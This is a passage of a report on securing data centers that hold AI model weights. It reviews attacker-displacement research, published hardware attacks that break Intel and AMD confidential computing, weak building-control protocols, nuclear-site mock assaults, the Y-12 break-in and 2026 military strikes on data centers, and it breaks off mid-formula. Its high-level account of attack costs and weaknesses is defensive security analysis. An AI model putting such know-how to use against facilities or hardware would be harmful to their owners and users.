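The hijackers' motives raise a more serious doubt. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, assembled data on 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003. They had especially complete information on 828 attempts from before 1986, which they sorted by apparent purpose. They estimated how each policy changed the hazard, or the rate of new attempts.

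After the security changes of early 1973, the hazard fell by 63% for hijackings without a terrorist purpose and by 48% for terrorist ones. Only the first fall was statistically significant. The terrorist estimate comes from just 123 hijackings and is compatible with anything from a 76% fall to a 17% rise, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. These results are too uncertain to support Dugan and colleagues' conclusion that the policies had no impact on terrorist hijackings.

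Their data also make complete displacement harder to believe. If hijackings averaged 16 a quarter from 1968 to 1972, there were about 320 in total. Dugan and colleagues classified only 123 as terrorist in the whole period up to 1985, so most of the early hijackers must have had other aims, such as a ransom or a flight to Cuba. A hijacker who wanted to reach Cuba had no reason to assassinate a diplomat instead. Unless terrorist groups replaced each lost hijacking with several easier attacks, much of the rise in kidnappings and assassinations probably had other causes. The 136% figure is therefore likely too high.

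### Other countries and other victims

Attackers can also move to another country. *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography* (Enders and Sandler, 2005) tested whether terrorists moved to poorer countries after September 11, 2001, when rich ones tightened security. It grouped more than 12,000 incidents from 1968 to 2003 by the income and region of the country where each began.

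Enders and Sandler found no general shift of attacks from rich countries to poor ones after September 11, except in attacks with American casualties. But rich countries already had few attacks, so there was little to displace. They found a shift toward the Middle East and Asia, especially in attacks on US targets. None of the new attacks on Americans took place on US soil, and they conclude that homeland security had "secured America, but not necessarily Americans". Better defenses at home may explain this, but so may the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which created new grievances and put more Americans within reach. The data cover little more than two years after September 11.

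Brandt and Sandler (2010), in *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, looked for dates at which the usual number of attacks on each kind of target changed. As governments got better at stopping attacks on officials and soldiers, terrorists turned more to businesses and private individuals. Data centers are business targets, so this shift is a warning to their owners. But Brandt and Sandler also found that terrorists increasingly wanted to kill people. Hardening doesn't explain that trend, which makes a nearly empty building a less attractive target.

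Hardening doesn't always send attackers elsewhere, because they may value a target enough to attack it anyway. Military sites are among the best defended, yet Small Wars Journal counts 7,700 terrorist attacks on them from 2018 to 2024, more than on government facilities. Many of these attacks may have been part of insurgencies, in which soldiers are the main enemy.

Attack counts also don't measure harm. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that attackers who bypassed buildings to strike people may have caused fewer incidents but more suffering. The four hijackings on September 11, 2001 killed about as many people as all transnational terrorism had from 1988 to 2000. But no hijackings began in the United States between 1991 and 1999, so the 1973 measures would still look like a lasting success if judged only by the number of hijackings.

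### Burglars and other ordinary criminals

Criminologists have many more cases to study. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of measures such as locks, lighting and cameras, which make crime harder or riskier without trying to change the people who commit it. They found 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement, with 574 checks in all.

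Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell somewhere the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Burglars may not know exactly where the protection ends, or may decide that an area with fewer easy targets is no longer worth the trip.

These percentages show how often researchers saw signs of each effect, not how much crime moved. To measure the amount, they compare the protected area with the ring around it and with a similar area elsewhere. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area and rise from 100 to 110 in the ring, while the comparison area stays at 100. Displacement has then cancelled 10 of the 40 prevented burglaries, or 25%. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data for this comparison. When crime moved in these cases, the increase in the ring tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

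The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide. Two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many of the original studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, and a few gave no supporting data.

Weak studies can easily miss displacement that is spread thinly over many places. Suppose a scheme prevents 50 burglaries in its target area, but 25 of them move to ten surrounding districts that normally have 100 each. Each district gets two or three more burglaries, but chance alone commonly changes a district's total by about ten, and the combined total for all ten by about 32. Displacement would cancel half the gain without showing clearly in the figures.

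Newer reviews agree that displacement is far from inevitable. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covers 43 studies of areas larger than single crime hot spots and reports that displacement was not common. The larger areas matter because a study of a few streets would miss a burglar who moves half a mile away. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British center for security research, also rates a spread of benefits as more likely than displacement. It lists 28 studies in which crime moved to another place, half of them involving surveillance schemes, mainly police patrols. When offenders thought the patrols were temporary, they typically waited for another time, so a data center that hires extra guards for a month after an attack may only postpone the next one.

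Wilson, Kimbrell and colleagues (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of crime prevention at particular places and were positive about the large majority of the measures. Such reviews often include the same experiments, so the 17 provide much less evidence than 17 independent reviews would.

### Why the results differ

Some of the difference between terrorism and crime comes from the attackers. A terrorist group has a goal that outlasts a failed plan, as well as members, money and time to prepare another. In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders compares such groups to businesses that economize on scarce resources. If one type of attack starts to require more resources, they turn to similar types. Someone who tries car doors on the way home has no comparable plan and will find it easiest to keep walking if the doors are locked.

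The research methods also differ. Enders and Sandler looked for other kinds of attack worldwide, for up to 15 years after the metal detectors were introduced. Criminologists have mostly looked for the same crime in nearby streets. Their studies would miss a professional burglar who moved to another city or took up fraud, while in a worldwide study a general rise in terrorism can look like displacement. The crime studies therefore probably underestimate displacement and the terrorism studies overestimate it, so the real difference is probably smaller than it looks.

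Hardening some targets can help protect others from terrorism too. Enders and Sandler found that attacks on diplomats fell along with hijackings after 1973. Dugan and colleagues found that new hijackings came sooner after several successful ones close together. They also estimate that the security changes of 1973 cut a hijacker's chance of success from 30% to 5% on flights from the United States. If successful hijackings attract imitators, foiling attempts at protected airports may also have made unprotected ones safer.

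Organized groups with a fixed goal probably still switch more readily than opportunists, but the evidence comes mainly from comparing separate studies of very different people. Dugan and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison and found no clear difference in how the two kinds of attacker responded to metal detectors.

### Which pattern fits data center attackers

A person who climbs a fence to steal copper cable probably behaves much like the offenders in the crime reviews. A gang that steals GPUs to order is closer to an organized group, because it has buyers waiting and can look for the same chips in a warehouse or on a truck. Vandals may resemble either type. A neighbor angry about generator noise has no reason to travel to another state, but a national campaign against AI can choose another site.

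Spies resemble the groups that Enders and Sandler studied, but when only one company has the model they want, they are more likely to target its employees or suppliers than another company. The embassy results show that people outside the walls can become the easier target. Insiders can also change their method or wait, but most can't easily switch to another employer because they have access to only one employer's systems.

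Armies have a fixed goal, many possible targets and the means to reach them, so they should switch readily if another target serves the same purpose. The 2026 strikes on Russian sites outside the Moscow region might be an example, but there are too few to test this statistically.

Criminals who attack over the internet fit neither pattern well. A ransomware gang can try thousands of companies in a day, and its next victim may be on another continent, so studies of neighboring streets are little help in predicting where it will go.

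Data centers differ from earlier targets even where the attackers are similar. Terrorists in the 1970s often wanted hostages and publicity, while attackers of data centers may want files, money or an outage. Hardening one data center may also protect others less than securing one house protects its neighbors. A burglar may not know which homes on a street have new locks, but anyone can see where a campus's fence ends, and the next campus may be hundreds of kilometers away. Shared protection is more promising, whether it comes from a common supplier or from police with counter-drone equipment who can cover several sites in a region.

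### How much of the gain is lost

For ordinary crime, displacement usually cancels only part of the gain from hardening, and often none of it. For opportunists at a data center, it would be reasonable to plan on losing a quarter of the gain, though no study has measured this there. For organized attackers with other good targets, an owner should expect to lose more than half. The estimates of 109% and 136% for metal detectors are better treated as a pessimistic case than as the norm. In the three-site example, displacement cancelled 54% of the gain when all the money went to the largest site.

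These shares count attacks, and the share of savings lost can be very different. Suppose hardening prevents ten attacks that would have cost $10 million each, but six move to sites where each costs $3 million. Displacement then cancels 60% of the reduction in attacks but only 18% of the savings. If the six instead moved to a shared substation and cost $20 million each, the total loss would rise from $100 million to $120 million, despite four fewer attacks.

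The owner of the hardened site might not notice, because other people would bear most of that loss. Governments and insurers therefore have reason to look at a whole region when they judge whether hardening has worked. The same problem supports Sandler's preference for measures that reduce a group's resources, such as money and weapons, because such measures should reduce every kind of attack at once.

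## What tests by researchers and mock attackers have broken

Statistics on past attacks show where attackers went, but little about how hard a particular defense is to break. Attacking the defense tests this directly. Researchers have run laboratory attacks on the chips meant to keep model weights secret, and security firms have looked for weaknesses in data centers' building control systems. The best public results on guards and fences come from US nuclear sites, where mock attackers stage regular assaults and three protesters once reached the wall of a uranium store.

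### Chips that keep data secret

Confidential computing is meant to keep model weights encrypted in a server's memory and give their owner signed proof of what the server is running. Intel sells two versions, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines (the simulated computers that cloud customers rent). AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

In 2025, two academic teams defeated this protection with small circuit boards placed between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven reports that their board cost less than 50 euros and extracted sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. WireTap extracted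 the secret key used to sign SGX's proofs. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the two attacks are complementary, since WireTap mainly reads secrets and Battering RAM mostly tampers with data.

Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. In October 2025 the WireTap team extended its method to current servers and called the new attack TEE.fail. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, while theirs cost under $1,000. The attack defeated SGX, TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP, which includes a feature that AMD had added against earlier software attacks.

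The weakness is in how these chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so someone watching the memory can recognize values without the key. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger encryption on servers to protect up to a terabyte.

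Stolen signing keys matter more to AI companies than data stolen from one machine, because an attacker can use a key to sign false proof that an unprotected machine is protected. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work with no protection while passing Nvidia's confidential computing check. A company that releases its weights to any machine with valid proof could therefore send them to a thief. The thief would only need to own a server with the right processor and trick the company into using it, without entering a guarded data center.

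Intel and AMD say they never promised to stop attackers who can touch the hardware. Intel (2025) cites its 2021 paper, which excluded such attacks from its protection, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalog of security flaws. It adds that an optional mode on newer processors gives some extra protection against Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position after the TEE.fail attack (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD ruled out a fix on the same grounds (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how existing chips encrypt memory.

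This is a fair reply to a company that runs its models in its own guarded data centers. The chips are designed to resist an attacker who controls the software, and the building has to keep out anyone who would attack them with a circuit board. But the KU Leuven researchers list maintenance staff among the people who could carry out their attack, and say it leaves no trace. Technicians with badges are among the people an owner would most want encryption to stop. The reply is also less helpful to customers who chose confidential computing because they didn't want to trust whoever holds the machine.

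Physical attacks became more practical in 2026. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) presented a small board that makes a server's memory keep old data after the processor has sent new data. Earlier boards for current servers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. This one runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and on TDX it can forge the signed proof. The attacker also needs control of the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

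Two other attacks need no added hardware, so the vendors' reply doesn't cover them. *Mior* (2026) shows that someone who controls a cloud server's software can stop an AMD processor from setting up important memory protections, and can then read or change a customer's protected data or forge the proof. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data from inside the processor, and AMD gave that flaw an entry in the public catalog. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes both attackers as rogue cloud hosts, which AMD designed SEV-SNP to stop.

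| Attack | Protection it broke | Access the attacker needs | Cost of added hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX, AMD SEV | Physical | Under €50 |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX | Physical | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Physical, plus control of software | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Physical, plus control of software | Low, no figure given |
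| Mior (2026) | SEV-SNP | Control of software | None |
| SKYFALL (2026) | SEV-SNP | Control of software | None |

The board used in these attacks fits the $1,000 budget of the weakest attacker on RAND's scale, but a server with the right processor costs far more than the board. That attacker would also lack the skill to invent the attacks. Repeating a published attack is easier than inventing one, so the total cost will probably fall.

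Some services now check who hosts a machine as well as what it runs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic and proposes that each data center operator sign a certificate for every processor it manages. An attacker's own server would then fail the check even with forged proof of what it runs. In tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The method assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the operator's machines, so it still relies on cages, guards and vetting.

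The customer also has to be sure that its data goes to the machine it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a customer could verify a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Sakurai suggests that the operator's certificates could help here too.

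Confidential computing is still worth having. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked its use for AI fourth in importance among the measures they considered. Every attack in the table requires control of the server's software or access to its circuit board, and a thief with only a customer's stolen password has neither. But an owner who relies on the signed proof instead of knowing where the machine is and who can open it is assuming protection that the vendors don't promise.

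### Building controls with no passwords

Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, published in July 2026 by the company's research group Team82, is the largest public study of data center building controls. It covers 750,805 devices at some of the world's biggest data centers. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that monitor or run physical equipment. The study inventories the devices, the software they run and the systems they communicate with, but it doesn't report any attempts to break in.

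Team82 found that 88% of building management devices use insecure communication protocols. The most common are BACnet and Modbus, which engineers designed decades ago for closed networks. These devices use them without checking who sent a command, so anyone who can reach a device can give it commands. The security of the surrounding network is often a device's only protection.

Very few of the devices are directly on the internet. Many more are what Team82 calls "one hop" away, meaning they communicate with another system that makes risky connections to the internet.

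| Equipment | Devices | Directly on the internet | One hop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution to racks | 6,486 | 14 | 41% |
| Cooling and ventilation | 3,695 | 1 | 33% |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 20% |
| Building management | 39,335 | 266 | 14% |

An intruder would still have to take over the neighboring system and reach the device from there, and the study doesn't measure how often that would work. The last column therefore counts possible routes, some of which may not work.

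Other figures also need care. The study reports that 0.4% of power, cooling and similar devices are directly on the internet, but its own counts (993 of 174,577) give 0.6%. It counts 39,335 building management devices in one place and 66,395 in another. One headline finding is that 23% of smart sensors and similar devices have flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but this covers only 2,150 of the 96,108 devices in that category. The study doesn't give the number of sites or explain how Team82 chose them, and Claroty sells products that address the problems it describes. The finding about protocols is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker could do.

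TrendAI, another security company, searched public records of internet-connected devices within one kilometer of more than 1,000 US data centers. It found 6,300 building and industrial control devices, or about six per data center. Many of these may belong to nearby offices, shops or hospitals.

Flaws in specific products are stronger evidence. TechRadar describes a set of flaws in a power protection system that an attacker could use to shut down every server depending on it. Another set, in cooling controllers made by Trane, could give an attacker full control without a password.

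Claroty found outdated software on 40% of building management devices. It acknowledges that updating a building controller or backup battery system requires planned downtime and can go wrong. Operators have reason to postpone an update that might stop the cooling, but the flaw remains until they install it. Claroty's main recommendation is to separate the controls from other networks, which is quicker than updating.

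Spare equipment helps less against attacks than against breakdowns. If two cooling units have the same controller with the same flaw, an intruder who can stop one can stop the other. Claroty warns that operators who rely on spare hardware may overlook this.

### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, tests each plant's guards every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the method used in 2025. Inspectors walk around the site, study its defenses and rehearse attacks on a model. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active special operations troops. A mock attack team with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor, while a separate guard force continues to protect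 the plant.

In 2025 the guards performed effectively in 30 of 33 exercises, some of which were at a nuclear fuel facility. They performed ineffectively in two, and their performance in the other was marginal because the attackers reached some but not all of the equipment they needed. Since 2018 the guards have performed ineffectively in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year.

Earlier results were much worse. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security before the tests. The results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier figures are for plants and the later ones are for exercises, and the rules had changed. Still, some of the improvement is probably real, since plants have to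 correct the serious weaknesses that the exercises reveal.

The exercises measure how well forewarned guards defend against an attack that the plant should be able to stop. The mock attackers are only as strong as the design basis threat, and the guards know a test is coming because the inspectors have just walked around their site. A pass rate of 91% therefore does not mean that a plant would stop 91% of real attacks.

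The tests will become less independent after 2028, when the NRC plans to watch a single exercise that each plant runs itself. The change is part of a wider effort to reduce inspection work and have plants find their own weaknesses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to phasing out NRC-led inspections. The group has long criticized the nuclear industry, but a 2012 break-in at a weapons site supports its concern about operators evaluating their own security.

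### Three protesters at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee, owned by the US Department of Energy (DOE), processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. Early on July 28, 2012, three people cut through three fences, reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium, and defaced the outside wall. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the government watchdog group POGO, reports that they were an 82-year-old nun and two other opponents of nuclear weapons, and that a single guard arrived 20 minutes later.

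The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that the alarms had worked and that the guards knew at once that several had gone off. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a movable camera at the area, against the rules, and did not notice the intruders on the screen. The fixed camera that should have shown the spot had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance workers. The first guard to reach the scene took a phone call in the vehicle and noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender.

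Frequent false alarms help explain why the guards were so slow to react. If a site had 20 false alarms a night and one real intrusion in ten years, only about one alarm in 73,000 would be real, so a guard who ignored every alarm would almost always be right. Sites usually address this problem with working cameras.

The inspector general traced the broken equipment to decisions made long before that night. Managers had classed the cameras as less than critical, so repairs could wait. Routine tests checked whether a device was sending a signal, but not whether all its features worked. One contractor maintained the equipment, and another employed the guards and had cut their patrols to save money. The government had also dropped a planned barrier around the building, though officials disagreed about whether cost was the reason.

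Y-12 had nevertheless received good ratings, based on the contractors' assessments of themselves. In its defense, the agency in charge cited a May 2012 review, completed two months before the break-in, that found a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general replied that this review covered only the alarm system. The sensors did detect the intruders, but the guards didn't act on the alarms in time.

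After the break-in, Y-12 repaired most of its critical equipment, reduced false alarms, added barriers and put the guards and the equipment under one contractor. One repaired camera failed again within days. DOE inspectors then came to test the guards, and one of them saw a copy of the next day's written test in a guard company official's vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. The office's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the test had leaked with its answers, and the inspectors had to rewrite it.

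### What a test can prove

Y-12 had gone years without a break-in before three protesters showed that its security was inadequate. *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft, argues that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but none can establish that it is secure, because the next attacker may try something new. Herley adds that nobody can prove a security measure unnecessary either, so lists of recommended measures tend to grow and rarely shrink. This makes RAND's eight independent layers for SL5 hard to challenge, since a site with six layers that survived every known attack might still fail against the next one.

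Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that the search for flaws also favors the attacker, who needs to find only one while the defender has to find them all. In a simplified version of his example, a program has 100,000 flaws, and finding any particular one takes an average of 100 million hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds almost 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only about 10%.

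The attacker's advantage is much smaller when the system is simple. If the program had 100 flaws, the same attacker would need about 1,000 years to find one. This is a good reason to protect model weights with small mechanisms that do one thing, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data. Independent layers also help, but at Y-12 poor maintenance and false alarms weakened several layers at once.

Tests can also measure what an attack costs, which is more useful to an owner than a claim that a system is secure. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the cost. TEE.fail showed that $1,000 was enough to read a server's memory, which had been estimated to cost $170,000. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one team couldn't succeed with the time and money it had.

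Testing also removes an attack when the owner or vendor can fix the flaw it reveals. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities, one of which let whoever controlled the server's software completely take over a protected virtual machine. Intel gave customers corrected software before the details became public in February 2026. An attacker can still break TDX with a circuit board, but this requires getting into the building or recruiting someone who works there, which costs more and carries a higher risk of arrest.

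Repeated tests can support a claim about how reliably a site stops one kind of attack, but only slowly. To be 95% confident that the site stops the attack at least nine times in ten, testers would have to see it do so 29 times in a row. At the nuclear plants' rate of two exercises every three years, that would take more than 40 years, by which time the guards and equipment would have changed. A few tests can therefore find serious weaknesses but can't show that such weaknesses are rare.

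AI companies haven't yet agreed on how to run such tests to simulate their most capable attackers. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for these tests second among all proposals for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells such tests. The nuclear cases suggest that any specification should require that the guards not know the test date and that someone other than the operator grade the result.

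## Military strikes on data centers in 2026

Public knowledge of how military attacks affect data centers comes from real strikes rather than tests. In 2026 Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, Russia struck data centers in Ukraine, and Ukraine struck data centers in Russia. Most of these sites ran ordinary websites, banking and business software, and only a few reportedly held AI supercomputers. But AI data centers have the same kinds of power supply, cooling and exposed buildings, and after an attack their owners have the same two fallbacks, other sites and other copies of the data.

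### Amazon's zones in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has three availability zones in its UAE region and a separate region in Bahrain. Early on March 1, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and shortly afterwards another drone struck close to one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted services including banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*.

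Amazon said at the time that the strikes damaged the buildings' structure, cut power to equipment, and in some places led to further damage from firefighting water (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). The drone in Bahrain damaged AWS infrastructure without hitting it directly.

By March 3, Amazon was advising customers to back up their data and move their work to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia. Customers in Bahrain had at least four weeks to do so before the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. Amazon later said that most customers in both countries had moved before the losses became permanent.

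On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon disclosed that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one UAE zone, mec1-az2. It was still working on the region's other two zones and shared infrastructure. In Bahrain, it could not restore any data kept only in that region, whichever zone it was in. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what even its multi-zone services could withstand. Customers there could therefore lose all their copies even if they had followed the usual advice to spread them over several zones.

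Iran said through the state-controlled Fars News Agency that it had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported its enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military used AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. Outsiders can therefore measure the attacks' effects on taxis and banks much better than their effects on the US war effort.

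### Data centers in Ukrainian cities

Russia began a concentrated series of strikes on Ukrainian data centers in September 2026, after years of attacking the country's power grid. A strike on September 23 cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Russia struck data centers in the city again that night (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages*, 2026).

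On September 24 the founder of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, announced that the Kyiv data center holding its equipment had been destroyed and could not say when service would return. About 95% of MiroHost's clients operated outside Ukraine, and the founder said their services were running normally. Another Kyiv provider said that six internet and hosting companies, including MiroHost, had suffered very heavy damage in two days, according to InternetUA's *РФ атакувала дата-центри і спричинила перебої з інтернетом* (2026).

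The strikes affected so many companies at once partly because the companies shared buildings. After the strikes damaged a Kyiv data center that housed network equipment for several large internet providers, a provider in Kamianske, hundreds of kilometers away, warned its customers of possible outages. Sharing a building is cheap and makes it easy to connect networks. But a customer who buys service from two companies in case one fails may not know that both keep their equipment in the same building.

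Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes the next two strikes, which had different results. On September 25 Russia hit a Kyiv office building with a data center belonging to Datagroup, a telecommunications company. Datagroup said its backup sites kept all its services running. A day later a strike forced a data center owned by Cosmonova to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. The contrast suggests that backup sites helped, though the Cosmonova site may also have taken more damage.

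Russia also hit some places more than once. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian forces struck one Kyiv data center twice on the morning of September 27 and that two children were among the injured, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Войска РФ дважды ударили по дата-центру в Киеве* (2026). A Kyiv internet provider had promised customers a stable connection by 9 p.m. on September 24, then reported that another strike had damaged its switching equipment. Quick repair, the standard remedy for an outage, achieves less when the attacker can strike again.

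On October 1, the parent company of dline.ua confirmed the destruction of its Kyiv data center, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026). On October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a Datagroup data center, and the company said it could not restore the site, according to the same outlet's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

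In the latest reported strike, Russian drones hit a data center in Dnipro overnight into December 2, according to Russia's Defense Ministry. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) repeats the ministry's statement that Ukraine's armed forces used the center to process intelligence and satellite images. This account comes only from the attacker, so the damage and the military use remain unconfirmed.

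The ministry had given the same reason in September, when it said that Ukrainian data centers "process and transmit intelligence data". A day later it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", which better fits an aim of cutting civilians off from the internet. The known effects were mostly civilian, but Ukraine would have good reason to keep any military losses secret.

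Several of the Ukrainian data centers were in city office buildings, without the open ground and fences of a large AI campus, so their destruction is weak evidence of how well a purpose-built campus would survive the same drones. It is better evidence about copies and spare sites, which worked for a small hosting company just as they would for a large one. The Associated Press reports, in Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), that Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage.

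### Five Russian sites in eleven days

Ukraine's most damaging strikes on data centers hit Yandex, a Russian technology company that runs a search engine, taxis, food delivery and a large cloud service. Ukraine then struck data centers belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and VK, which owns the country's largest social network.

| Date | Site and owner | Reported damage | Reported effect on services |
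|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Yandex | One wing burned down | Site shut down |
| October 9 | Kaluga, Yandex | Several modules knocked out | Part of the site shut down |
| October 11 | Vladimir, Yandex | Extent not disclosed | Site shut down, cloud service in emergency mode |
| October 14 | Balakovo, Sberbank | Extent not disclosed | None, according to Sberbank |
| October 18 | Near St. Petersburg, VK | Extent not disclosed | None, according to VK, but monitors recorded problems |

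The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. Kaluga had 63 of these, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Evidence of heavy damage at Sasovo includes satellite images of the burned wing, and ServerNews' *Беспилотник атаковал ЦОД «Яндекса» в Рязанской области* (2026) reports that Yandex could not confirm that the equipment was repairable. ServerNews' *«Железное сердце Яндекса»* (2026) quotes Yandex's statement that it had completely lost several modules at Kaluga.

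People across Russia had trouble calling taxis, paying, ordering food and reading email. Yandex's voice assistant stopped working in some homes. Yandex's cloud service had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, though the company has not said how many the strikes affected. Banks, retailers and news sites depended on the service, and commercial courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings. Many of these organizations had no part in the war, but relying on Yandex exposed them to attacks on its data centers.

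Customers who wanted to leave had few alternatives. Kommersant's *С какими последствиями атак на ЦОДы столкнулись операторы центров* (2026) puts the unmet demand for data center capacity in Russia at 150 to 200 megawatts before the attacks. The loss of another 115 megawatts left more customers competing for scarce racks and servers.

On November 10, Yandex said that it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud data and had permanently lost the other 3%. *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that Yandex blamed ruined equipment and customers who had kept no external backups. The company said that customers who had switched on automated backups lost nothing. Yandex has an interest in blaming its customers, but its explanation matches what happened at Amazon and MiroHost, where copies stored elsewhere also survived.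 Because the 3% is a share of data rather than customers, a small business could have lost everything it stored.

The Sberbank strike is harder to interpret because the absence of an outage fits three explanations. A Sberbank executive confirmed the attack and said all the bank's systems were working normally, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. A Russian military blogger took this as proof that Sberbank had protected its site better than Yandex. But the supercomputer planned for Balakovo was not due to start operating until 2027, and h.ua's *У ніч проти 18 жовтня безпілотники масовано атакували Санкт-Петербург і Ленінградську область* (2026), a report on a small Ukrainian news site, describes the whole data center as still under construction. If few services ran there yet, an attack could seriously damage the building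 without customers noticing. Sberbank may also have had enough spare capacity elsewhere to keep its services running.

VK also confirmed an attack but denied that it had affected any services. However, NetBlocks, which monitors internet connections, recorded VK's connectivity falling to 56% of normal, and an outage-tracking site received about 6,600 complaints that Sunday. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian social media giant VK faces disruptions after data center drone strike*, notes that it was not immediately clear whether the strike had caused these problems. Drones reportedly hit a neighboring substation too, and parts of St. Petersburg lost power, so grid problems could have caused some of the disruption.

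Companies in a war may play down damage to reassure customers and to avoid telling the attacker what worked. Russian owners had another reason, because a decree from August 2026 lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. An admission of permanent loss, such as Amazon's or Yandex's, is therefore more believable than an assurance that everything is running normally. Reports disagree even on simple facts such as which data center is the largest in Russia. Tom's Hardware says it is Kaluga, while Reuters says it is Balakovo.

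### Why spare sites ran out

Yandex practiced for the loss of a data center by regularly shutting down one of its six main sites and moving the work to the other five, according to a BBC report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* (2026). The drill is sensible for fires and equipment faults, because two large sites seldom fail at the same time by accident.

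Suppose each of six sites has a 1% chance of failing in any week, and that they fail independently. The chance that exactly *k* of them fail in the same week is

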